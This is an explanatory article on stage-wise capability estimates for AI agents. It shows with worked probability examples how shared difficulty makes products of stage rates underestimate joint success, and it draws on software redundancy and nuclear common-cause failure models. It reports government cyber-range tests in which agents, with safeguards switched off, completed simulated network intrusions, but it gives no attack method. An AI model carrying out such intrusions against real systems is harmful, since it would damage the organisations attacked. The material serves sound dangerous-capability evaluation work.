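# Stage-wise capability estimates for AI agents when failures share a common cause

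## What is a stage-wise capability estimate, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next move. Companies and governments test agents on long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated office network, partly to learn whether a model could do serious harm without human help. A stage-wise capability estimate is one way to turn such a test into a probability. The evaluator splits the task into stages that must all succeed for the task to succeed, measures how often the agent gets through each one, and multiplies the rates to get the product estimate. The evaluator wants to know the joint success rate, which is the true chance that every stage succeeds in the same run.

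The product estimate can be far from the joint success rate because stages often fail together. Some versions of the task may be hard throughout, so an agent that fails at one stage would probably have failed at the next too. Reliability engineers call a similar problem common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more components fail, as when a flood disables a pump and its backup.

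An instance is one concrete version of a task, such as a network with particular passwords. A run is one attempt by the agent at an instance. Ten runs on one network and one run on each of ten networks both produce ten results, but only the test on ten networks can show that some networks are harder than others.

### Why evaluators split tasks

Many of the abilities that worry evaluators show up rarely at first. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that an agent with success probability P needs 1/P runs on average to succeed once. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 1,000 runs, each of which can take hours. Even after 1,000 runs, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no success, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

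Stage rates take fewer attempts to measure than the whole-task rate. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 task has three stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. A hundred attempts at each stage would yield about ten successes each, and the product of the three measured rates would have a standard error of a little over half the true value. An evaluator would need about 3,400 whole runs to match that precision, though most would end in the first stage.

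Højmark and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the evaluator attempts each stage as many times as they would have run the whole task, the product never has a larger variance than the direct estimate, provided that the true stage rates multiply to the true success rate. They also note that stage results show where an agent gets stuck, which a count of failures does not. The proviso matters because low variance only means that repeated estimates would be close to each other, and they can all be close to the wrong value.

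### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one form of stage-wise estimate, the milestone method, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the evaluator first writes down milestones, natural subtasks that mark progress through the task, in a fixed order. The agent then attempts each milestone many times. From the second milestone onward it does not begin from scratch. The evaluator places it in a reference start state, a prepared state in which the earlier work is already complete, which in the 2024 paper came from a human-written "golden" solution. Multiplying the success rates gives the estimate for the whole task:

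P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

M₁ stands for completing the first milestone, and the vertical bar means "given that". This product is a simplified form of the Bayesian calculation Phuong and colleagues used to combine the rates.

One of their tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, suits the method well. Its three milestones are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, which seem impossible to reorder or skip. Most tasks allow more freedom. A programmer can often fix two bugs in either order, and an agent may reach the right answer without passing a checkpoint the evaluator expected. Such a run succeeds, but the product doesn't count it as a success. Højmark and colleagues found estimates that were too low when they graded agents on final answers alone.

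It is unclear how many evaluators still use the full method. But anyone with a list of stage scores can multiply them, and the result is meaningful only if the same conditions hold.

### Conditional and marginal rates

For stages that must all succeed, probability theory supplies an exact formula, the chain rule. Writing A₁ for success at the first stage, A₂ for success at the second, and so on:

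P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The formula holds even if the stages are not independent. For two stages, it follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(A₂ | A₁) is P(A₁ and A₂) divided by P(A₁), so multiplying it by P(A₁) gives P(A₁ and A₂). Each further stage multiplies the result by another conditional probability.

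Each factor after the first is a conditional stage rate, which is how often a stage succeeds among runs in which all earlier stages succeeded. A marginal stage rate is how often a stage succeeds over all instances tested, whatever happened at the other stages. The two are easy to confuse because either could be described as how good the agent is at, say, stage 2.

For example, an evaluator might take 100 instances of a two-stage task and have the agent attempt both stages of each. When the agent fails stage 1, the evaluator gives it a reference start state for stage 2.

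| | Stage 2 succeeds | Stage 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 succeeds | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Stage 1 fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each stage has a marginal rate of 0.60, so the product of the marginal rates is 0.36. But the agent completed both stages on 45 instances, so the joint success rate is 0.45. The conditional rate of stage 2 is 45 out of 60, or 0.75, and by the chain rule the joint rate is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Multiplying the marginal rates would have given the right answer if the stages were independent, meaning that stage 2 succeeded 60% of the time whether or not stage 1 did. With more than two stages, multiplying the marginal rates gives the right answer if each stage's success rate is the same when all earlier stages succeeded as it is overall.

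Shared failures raise the joint success rate above the product here, but whether they help or hurt depends on the kind of system. A task whose stages must all succeed is a series system, which works only if every part works. A redundant system, like a reactor with a backup pump, works if enough of its parts do. For example, if two parts each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a series system of the two works 81% of the time, and a redundant system that needs only one of them works 99% of the time. If the parts always fail together, both systems work 90% of the time, which is better for the series system and worse for the redundant one.

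The milestone method's formula uses conditional rates, but measuring from reference start states supplies marginal ones. In principle, the formula is exact for any task that requires the milestones in order. (It conditions only on the previous milestone, which is enough because under a strict order an agent cannot complete the fourth milestone without the first three.) But a reference start state lets the agent try the second stage on every instance, including those where it would have failed the first. Over many instances this yields the marginal rate, 60 out of 100 in the table, while the chain rule requires the conditional rate, 45 out of 60.

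A task with only one instance avoids that problem because it has no easy and hard instances to mix, but the evaluator must still choose a start state. An agent that has passed a milestone may have done tidy or barely adequate work, and it may have used up most of its time. The true conditional rate averages over all the states in which the agent's own successful runs leave it, whereas a human-written solution provides only one state, which may not be typical. Højmark and colleagues instead restarted the agent from its own successful runs, with only the messages it had left.

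### A 32-step example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, including reconnaissance, credential theft and movement between machines. AISI runs the agent from the beginning rather than from reference start states, and records how many steps it completes. The range has only one instance, so repeated runs measure how much the agent's results vary by chance on this network, but not how well it would do on others.

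*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run reached 22 steps. Two months after the last of those releases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model also finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 runs, which no model had done before. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

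The following calculations are illustrations based on AISI's figures. Suppose an evaluator knew only that the agent completes an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and wanted to estimate its chance of finishing. A naive estimate would treat 22/32, or 0.6875, as the success rate for each step and raise it to the 32nd power, which gives about a 6 in a million chance of completing all 32. If that were right, the probability of three or more finishes in ten runs would be roughly 3 in 100 trillion.

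The mistake is to read the share of steps completed as a success rate per attempted step. If the steps form a strict chain, a run that stops at the tenth step has passed nine steps, failed one and never tried the other 22, but the score counts all 23 as missing. The figure of 0.6875 is then an average of marginal rates, each of which already includes every failure at an earlier step. Multiplying these rates counts a failure at the first step 32 times, a failure at the second step 31 times, and so on. Multiplying is also unnecessary, because in a strict chain only a run that has passed the first 31 steps can pass the last one. The marginal rate of the last step is therefore the joint success rate, which AISI observed directly at 3 in 10.

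We can estimate the conditional rate from the average if we also assume that every step has the same conditional rate q. A run then completes at least k steps with probability qᵏ, so the expected number of completed steps is q + q² + … + q³². Setting this sum equal to 22 gives q of about 0.976, and the probability of completing all 32 steps is then q³², or about 0.46. The earlier calculation gave 6 in a million from the same average. An agent with a true success rate of 0.46 would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, so AISI's count is not very surprising under this assumption.

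The number of finishers can improve the estimate. The ten runs completed about 220 steps in total and seven stopped short, which makes about 220 successes in 227 attempts. That gives a conditional success rate of 0.969 per step and a 0.37 chance of completing the whole chain. A constant rate is still a crude assumption. AISI's runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The first method, which uses only the average, implies about a 0.22 chance of finishing, yet none of its ten runs finished. Both models finished less often than predicted from their averages, as one would expect if a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest, but ten runs per model are too few to tell.

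The steps may not be strictly ordered. AISI describes a sequence from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, and McFadyen and colleagues write of an "attack chain". These descriptions suggest an order among the broad phases, but they do not establish that each of the 32 steps requires the one before it. If an agent can skip a step or do two in either order, a score of 22 no longer shows where the run stopped, and the equation for q fails. The count of 3 finished runs in 10 does not depend on the order, which is a good reason to trust it over any calculation from the average.

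AISI's other range from that time, Cooling Tower, shows that a marginal rate may reveal little about a late stage. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, and AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model's conditional rate on the later steps was unknown.

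AISI published the next results in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs.

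A stage-wise estimate would be useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose chance of success might be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, but is unnecessary for a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12. However, AISI planted no deliberate route through Zero Energy, and the successful models found their own attack paths. An evaluator would therefore struggle to list in advance the milestones that every successful attack must pass.

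## Why does shared difficulty make the product too low, and by how much?

In the earlier example of 100 instances, the product estimate was 0.36 and the joint success rate was 0.45. The difference of 0.09 is the covariance of the two outcomes, a measure of how strongly two quantities tend to be high or low together.

### The gap for two stages

Let X₁ be 1 if stage 1 succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define X₂ in the same way for stage 2. Averaged over many instances, X₁ gives the marginal stage rate p₁ and X₂ gives p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only if both stages succeed, so its average is the joint success rate. The covariance is the average of (X₁ − p₁)(X₂ − p₂), and multiplying out the brackets gives:

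Cov(X₁, X₂) = P(both succeed) − p₁p₂

The right-hand side is the joint success rate minus the product estimate. The identity holds regardless of why the stages are linked. If success at one stage tends to go with success at the other, the covariance is positive and the product is too low. If the stages are independent, the covariance is zero and the product is right. If success at one stage tends to go with failure at the other, the covariance is negative and the product is too high.

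Failures have the same covariance as successes, because swapping success and failure reverses the sign of both brackets in the covariance formula. In the example, both stages failed on 25 instances, compared with the 16 predicted by multiplying their failure rates. Shared failures therefore help a series system, which needs both stages to succeed, and hurt a redundant one, which needs only one to succeed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves both results for systems of two AI agents.

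### Many stages and one difficulty

The identity gives the size of the gap but not its cause. In agent tests, an obvious candidate is shared difficulty, a property of an instance that raises or lowers the chance of success at several stages at once. Suppose the agent passes stage i with probability sᵢ(d) on an instance of difficulty d, and that sᵢ(d) never increases with d. Suppose also that the stages are independent among instances of equal difficulty, which excludes errors that spread from stage to stage.

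On instances of difficulty d, the agent then completes all n stages with probability s₁(d) × s₂(d) × … × sₙ(d). The joint success rate is the average of this product over all instances. The product estimate averages each stage's success probability over all instances first, then multiplies the averages. Under these assumptions, the joint success rate is at least as large as the product estimate.

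The proof for two stages takes a few lines. Pick two instances at random, with difficulties d and d′. Neither stage has a better chance on the harder of the two, so the differences s₁(d) − s₁(d′) and s₂(d) − s₂(d′) cannot have opposite signs. Their product is therefore never negative, and neither is its average over all pairs of instances:

average of [s₁(d) − s₁(d′)] × [s₂(d) − s₂(d′)] ≥ 0

Multiplying out gives four terms. In two of them, both stages use the same instance, and each of these averages to the joint success rate. The other two have a minus sign and use a different instance for each stage. Each averages to the product estimate because the evaluator picked the instances independently. So twice the joint rate minus twice the product estimate is at least zero.

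The two-stage result extends to three stages if we treat stages 2 and 3 as one stage with success probability s₂(d)s₃(d). This probability also never rises with difficulty, so the result applies first to stage 1 and the combined stage, then to stages 2 and 3. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of stages. If the agent always has some chance of success at every stage, the two sides of the inequality are equal only when difficulty affects at most one stage.

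The proof holds for any factor d that moves all the stages' success probabilities in the same direction, not only for difficulty in the everyday sense. One such factor is the evaluator's uncertainty about how capable the agent is.

### How large the error gets

In an invented example, an agent passes each stage with probability 0.9 on the easy half of the instances and 0.3 on the other half. Every stage then has a marginal pass rate of 0.6. With four stages, the product estimate is 0.6⁴, or 0.130, but the joint success rate is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 0.332.

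| Stages | Product estimate | Joint success rate | Joint rate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.332 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.174 | 29 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.061 | about 1,700 |

The two-stage row has the same rates as the 100-instance example, so a mix of easy and hard instances could have produced that table.

The error grows because hard instances tend to fail early. Half of all instances are easy, but easy ones make up 75% of those that pass stage 1, 90% of those that pass stage 2 and 96% of those that pass stage 3. The conditional stage rate therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88 over the first four stages and approaches 0.9, while the product estimate still uses 0.6 for every stage. Late in a long chain, each additional stage multiplies the ratio of the actual success rate to the product estimate by about 1.5.

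In a long chain, the joint success rate depends almost entirely on the share of easy instances and the agent's success rate on them. With ten stages, the hard half contributes about 3 successes per million instances. But the hard instances still lower every marginal rate, and the product estimate includes that reduction ten times.

How much the agent's chances vary between instances matters as much as the number of stages. If the success probability is the same at every stage of an instance, and has mean μ and variance σ² across instances, a standard approximation is:

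joint success rate ≈ μⁿ × [1 + (n(n − 1)/2) × σ²/μ²]

The term n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of stages. Two stages make one pair, four make six and ten make 45, so a spread that hardly matters in a short task can matter a lot in a long one. If the easy and hard instances had stage rates of 0.7 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, the joint rate would be only 1.17 times the product with four stages, but 2.4 times with ten. The approximation is exact for two stages and good when the spread is small. For ten stages with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, it gives a factor of about 12, less than half the true 29.

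An agent cannot complete the whole task more often than it completes its hardest stage, so the joint success rate cannot exceed the lowest marginal rate. If four stages each have a marginal rate of 0.95, the product is 0.815 and the joint rate is at most 0.95, which is 1.17 times the product, however strong the dependence between stages.

The product can be too low by a much larger factor when stage rates are low. The 1-in-1,000 task described earlier had three stages with a rate of 0.1 each, so its joint success rate could be as high as 0.1, a hundred times the product. Suppose the agent has an even chance at every stage on a fifth of the instances and no chance on the rest. Each marginal rate is still 0.1, but the joint success rate is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 1 in 40. Stage-wise estimates are used mainly because successes are rare, which is also when shared difficulty can cause the largest relative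 errors.

### The precedent in software reliability

Software engineers encountered the same mathematics in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that teams working apart would produce programs that failed independently. Two versions that each failed once in a thousand runs would then fail together once in a million.

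Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why separate work is not enough. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two versions at random and runs both on x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, this becomes:

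P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability of joint failure under independence. The variance is the covariance from the two-stage identity when both parts have the same difficulty. Since a variance cannot be negative, two versions chosen this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that they fail independently only if θ is constant, apart from inputs with zero probability.

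They explained the result with two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. Although neither coin affects the other, seeing one tail makes the second condition more likely, which makes another tail more likely.

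Shared difficulty can matter even when the average failure rate is low, because its effect depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which a program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, with most inputs causing no failures. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with the uneven difficulties they assumed, reaching that level took seventeen versions.

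*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an even more lopsided example. All the programs handle the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each remaining input defeats between 10% and 70% of the programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times the product of their individual failure rates.

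To apply this to an agent, we replace the two versions facing one input with two stages of one instance, and failure with success. The agent's variation from run to run replaces the variation among programmers. The analogy is imperfect because the two stages do different jobs, unlike two versions of a program, so an instance that is hard at stage 1 need not be hard at stage 2.

A later model handles this better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that teams develop by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

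P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This covariance can be negative. If most inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. The same could happen with an agent's stages. A network with many machines might take longer to map but offer more places to find a password, making one stage harder and another easier. That would break the assumption that all stages get harder together, and the product could be too high.

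Negative covariance seems hard to find in practice, at least for software. According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from programs that people had written separately. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, a case Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

### Programs that failed together

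The separately written programs came from the best-known test of the independence assumption, described in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the experimenters then ran all the versions on a million random inputs.

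Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, including two that each caused eight to fail. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, about 126 inputs would have caused multiple failures, a tenth of the number observed.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others. The students' answers fit this explanation, since they named surprisingly similar parts when asked which had given them the most trouble. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. In either case, some inputs cause many programs to fail, which is all that Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires.

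Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification and AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running a range of models, wrote the final set of 48 programs in three languages. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

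Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the specification's fifteen launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs with this mistake, whichever agent wrote them, therefore fail on the same inputs, where that difference changes the answer.

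When programs fail together more often than expected, the cause may be hard inputs or shared blind spots, and the excess alone isn't enough to tell which. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from twelve language models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, their baseline predicts two shared failures. This treats every test as equally hard. They note that difficulty varies, and they analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce the effect of that variation.

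Even so, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than the baseline predicted. Majority votes among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. Whether shared failures come from a hard instance or from a gap in the agent's knowledge that several stages expose matters little when multiplying stage rates, because both can make success at one stage a sign of success at the next.

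These experiments tested programs working on the same problem rather than successive stages of a task. They show that shared difficulty can be large even when the designers have tried to remove it, but an evaluator cannot use them to estimate how large it is between stages such as reconnaissance and credential theft.

### Why checking pairs of stages is not enough

With two stages, a positive covariance means the product is too low, but with three stages, a positive covariance between every pair does not guarantee this. In the following example, again with invented numbers, an agent attempts all three stages on 100 instances.

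| Result | Instances |
|---|---|
| All three stages succeed | 3 |
| Exactly two succeed | 69 (23 for each pair) |
| Exactly one succeeds | 3 (1 for each stage) |
| None succeeds | 25 |

Each stage succeeds on 50 of 100 instances, so the product estimate is 0.5³, or 0.125. Each pair of stages succeeds together on 26 instances, slightly more than the 25 expected under independence, so every pairwise covariance is positive. Yet all three stages succeed together on only 3 instances, so the product is about four times too high.

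This pattern could arise if a quarter of the instances were hard at every stage and most of the others contained a single trap, equally likely to be in any of the three stages. The hard quarter makes the pairs of stages look positively related, while the traps make an agent very unlikely to get through all three. The inequality proved above shows that a single difficulty that makes every stage harder could not produce these numbers on its own.

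The general formula of Bhardwaj and colleagues shows where the pairwise check goes wrong. For three stages it reads:

P(all succeed) − p₁p₂p₃ = Cov(X₁, X₂X₃) + p₁ × Cov(X₂, X₃)

The last term involves a pair of single stages and contributes only +0.005. The other covariance is between success at stage 1 and success at both later stages. It equals 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.26, or −0.10, and an evaluator who measured only single stages and pairs would miss it, even though it is the larger term in magnitude. The two terms add up to −0.095, which equals 0.03 − 0.125.

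A safer condition is that no stage's conditional rate is below its marginal rate. By the chain rule, the product then cannot be too high. The illustration violates this condition at the third stage, which succeeds on half of all instances but on only 3 of the 26 where the first two stages succeeded.

Pairwise results can still settle the direction of the error if the dependence is strong enough. Let each stage have success rate p and each pair of stages succeed together at rate q. The instances that pass stage 1 are a share p of the total. They include those that also pass stage 2 and those that also pass stage 3, each a share q of the total. If 2q is larger than p, these two groups must overlap by at least 2q − p, and the instances in the overlap pass all three stages. In the illustration, this bound is only 0.02, far below the product. In the mixture with stage rates of 0.9 and 0.3, p is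 0.6 and q is 0.45, so the joint rate must be at least 0.30. That is above the three-stage product of 0.216, and the true rate is 0.378.

Knowing the success rate of each stage and each pair of stages is still not enough to determine how often all the stages succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two sets of probabilities for three stages, with identical rates for every stage and every pair. The probability that all three stages succeed is 0.392 in one set and 0.330 in the other.

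### Different instances and repeated runs

Differences in difficulty between instances make the stages dependent only when results are averaged over instances. In the four-stage mixture, an evaluator who tested a single easy instance repeatedly would measure 0.9 at each stage and correctly predict a joint rate of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The same method would correctly predict 0.3⁴, or 0.008, for a single hard instance. When the evaluator pools the two kinds of instance, the stages look dependent because success at one stage is a sign that the instance is easy.

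Statisticians can divide the covariance of two stages into two parts accordingly:

total covariance = average covariance within an instance + covariance of the stage rates between instances

For repeated runs on one fixed instance, the second part is zero, so any remaining dependence must come from something that varies between runs. An agent might choose a good plan at the start of some runs and a poor one in others, or sometimes notice a detail early on that helps throughout. The plan could then take the place of difficulty in the earlier example. If the agent chose each kind of plan in half its runs, and had a 0.9 chance of success at every stage with a good plan and 0.3 with a poor one, a single instance would produce the same 0.130 and 0.332 as before.

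The product could therefore be accurate on The Last Ones, AISI's single simulated company network, and still be far too low as an estimate of the average over many companies' networks.

There is good evidence that tasks differ greatly in how hard they are for agents, though it concerns whole tasks rather than stages. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) analyses data from METR, which runs agents several times on each of many tasks. If the runs on a given task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that r runs on a randomly chosen task all succeed is the average of pʳ over the tasks. That average is larger than the rth power of the overall success rate unless every task has the same p. This is the same inequality as for stages, with runs taking their place.

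Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs on a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. METR's tasks vary widely in how long they take a human, and probably differ from each other more than instances of a single task do. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the effect is the same size for the stages of one task, but these results make it hard to justify assuming, without checking, that all instances are equally difficult.

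## How does the beta-factor model represent a common cause?

An evaluator who accepts that stages fail together still has to estimate how often they do. Nuclear risk analysts have had the same problem since the 1970s, because they can rarely observe the joint failures they want to predict. If a reactor loses its outside power supply, diesel generators have to start and keep the cooling pumps running. A plant has at least two generators in case one fails, and regular tests show how often a single generator fails to start. But a plant may run for decades without all of its generators failing at once, so analysts have to calculate the probability that they will. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities can give a figure that is far too low, since one batch of bad fuel could stop every generator.

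According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), common-cause failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage in most of the then-recent risk assessments of nuclear plants. Pumps and motor-operated valves contributed most in six Swedish assessments, while American ones gave somewhat more weight to diesel generators and batteries.

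Analysts distinguish the failure cause from the coupling factor. The failure cause is the reason a component failed, such as corrosion or a valve left shut. The coupling factor is what components share that exposes them to the same cause. If a faulty maintenance procedure leads a technician to leave one pump's valve shut, the backup pump is at risk only if the plant uses the same procedure on it. The IAEA lists other coupling factors, including shared design, manufacturer, location and environment.

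Components that look different can still share a weakness. At the Surry plant in the United States, two pump systems driven by electric motors and one driven by a turbine supplied emergency water to the steam generators. Analysts found a way for steam to get into all three and stop them pumping. They gave this mechanism its own term in their model, as the IAEA advises whenever analysts know of a specific mechanism. The beta factor covers the shared causes that no one has modelled separately.

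### One number for the shared part

Karl Fleming, an American reliability engineer, proposed the beta factor in the mid-1970s. It is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from a cause which fails the whole group. If each component fails with probability Q, the shared cause accounts for βQ, and the remaining (1 − β)Q comes from causes that affect only that component. Two redundant components both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons. When failures are rare, the probability is close to:

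P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

In an invented example, each of two pumps fails on one demand in 1,000 and beta is 0.1. The first term is then 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Both pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three once in 10,000 demands, even though the second term would fall to less than 1 in a billion.

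The beta-factor model represents a common cause as a lethal shock, which fails the whole group of components. The only other shocks it allows are those that fail a single component. It belongs to a family of models in which sudden shocks disable one or more components at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) traces the models used in plant risk assessment back to one by Marshall and Olkin, in which some shocks can hit several components together.

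To estimate beta, analysts sort recorded failures into single failures and failures of the whole group. They then divide the number of component failures that came from shared events by the total number of component failures. Suppose some pairs of pumps had 20 single failures and one event that disabled both pumps of a pair. Two of the 22 component failures came from the shared event, so beta is about 0.09. With no shared events the estimate would have been zero, and with two it would have been 0.17.

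Because one event can change the estimate so much, analysts pool records from many plants. They assume that the ratio of shared failures to all failures carries over to the plant they are studying, even if its pumps fail more or less often than average. O'Connor and Mosleh discuss the limits of models built on such ratios in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. For example, the ratio does not identify what caused the failures, so analysts cannot use it to estimate how much a plant would gain by removing a particular cause.

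Analysts must also decide which components belong to the group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards this as a key step and usually groups components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It has warned that uncertainty in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

Beta for hardware is typically between about 0.01 and 0.1. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers score a design's defences against shared failures and use the score to assign a beta between 0.005 and 0.1. The main American guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989), sets out a detailed analysis that the IAEA considered very labour-intensive. The IAEA therefore suggested starting with a beta of 0.1 for every group,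 which it called "presumably conservative", and doing the detailed analysis only where the result affected the plant's overall risk.

Software has no equally well-established figures. Redundant controllers that run identical software share its design defects, so an input that triggers one defect can make every controller fail. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that there was no consensus method for modelling software reliability in nuclear plants. They describe industry guidance to assume instead that a software fault disables the entire safety system, and argue that this assumption can make digital controls look less safe than they are.

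### From redundant pumps to a series of stages

The approximation for two pumps works because their failures are rare. An agent's stages may fail 40% of the time, so the calculation for a series needs to be exact. Let c = βQ be the probability of a shared failure, which makes all m stages of a run fail. If no shared failure occurs, each stage still fails with some probability r, independently of the others. A stage succeeds only if it escapes both kinds of failure:

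1 − Q = (1 − c)(1 − r)

The whole task succeeds if there is no shared failure and none of the m stages fails for its own reasons. That has probability (1 − c)(1 − r)ᵐ. Replacing 1 − r with (1 − Q)/(1 − c) gives:

P(all m stages succeed) = (1 − Q)ᵐ / (1 − c)ᵐ⁻¹

The numerator is the product estimate. Each of its m factors includes 1 − c, the chance of avoiding the shared failure, although a run has to avoid that failure only once. Dividing by (1 − c)ᵐ⁻¹ removes the m − 1 extra copies of 1 − c.

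The formula gives the right answer at both extremes. If beta is 0, c is 0 and the joint success rate equals the product. If beta is 1, c equals Q and the joint success rate is 1 − Q, the success rate of a single stage. The joint rate cannot be higher than this.

Suppose each stage fails with probability 0.4 and beta is 0.5, so that c is 0.2. For four stages, the product is 0.6⁴, or 0.130, and dividing it by 0.8³ gives a joint success rate of 0.253. For ten stages, the joint rate is 0.045, compared with a product of 0.006. Each additional stage multiplies the ratio of the joint rate to the product by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Using the IAEA's screening value of 0.1 for beta, which is typical for hardware, would give a four-stage joint rate of 0.146, only slightly above the product of 0.130.

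When failures are rare, a shared cause makes little difference to a series system. If both pumps in the earlier example had to work, the chance of system failure would be about 0.0020 with independent failures and about 0.0019 with a beta of 0.1. The same beta made the redundant pair fail a hundred times as often as expected under independence. For a series system, the correction depends on c, which is large only if the stages fail often.

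The values 0.4 and 0.5 also fit the table of 100 instances from the first section, in which each of two stages succeeded 60 times and both succeeded 45 times. With two stages, the formula can be solved for the shared failure:

c = 1 − p₁p₂ / P(both succeed) = 1 − 0.36/0.45 = 0.2

Dividing the shared-cause probability of 0.2 by the failure rate of 0.4 gives a beta of 0.5. The counting method that analysts use for pumps would give 0.625, because 50 of the table's 80 stage failures occurred on the 25 instances where both stages failed. That method counts all 25 double failures as shared-cause failures, but under the model only 20 have a shared cause and the other five are coincidences. Analysts can usually ignore coincidences among reliable pumps because they are so rare, but they are common enough to affect the estimate when an agent fails 40% of the time.

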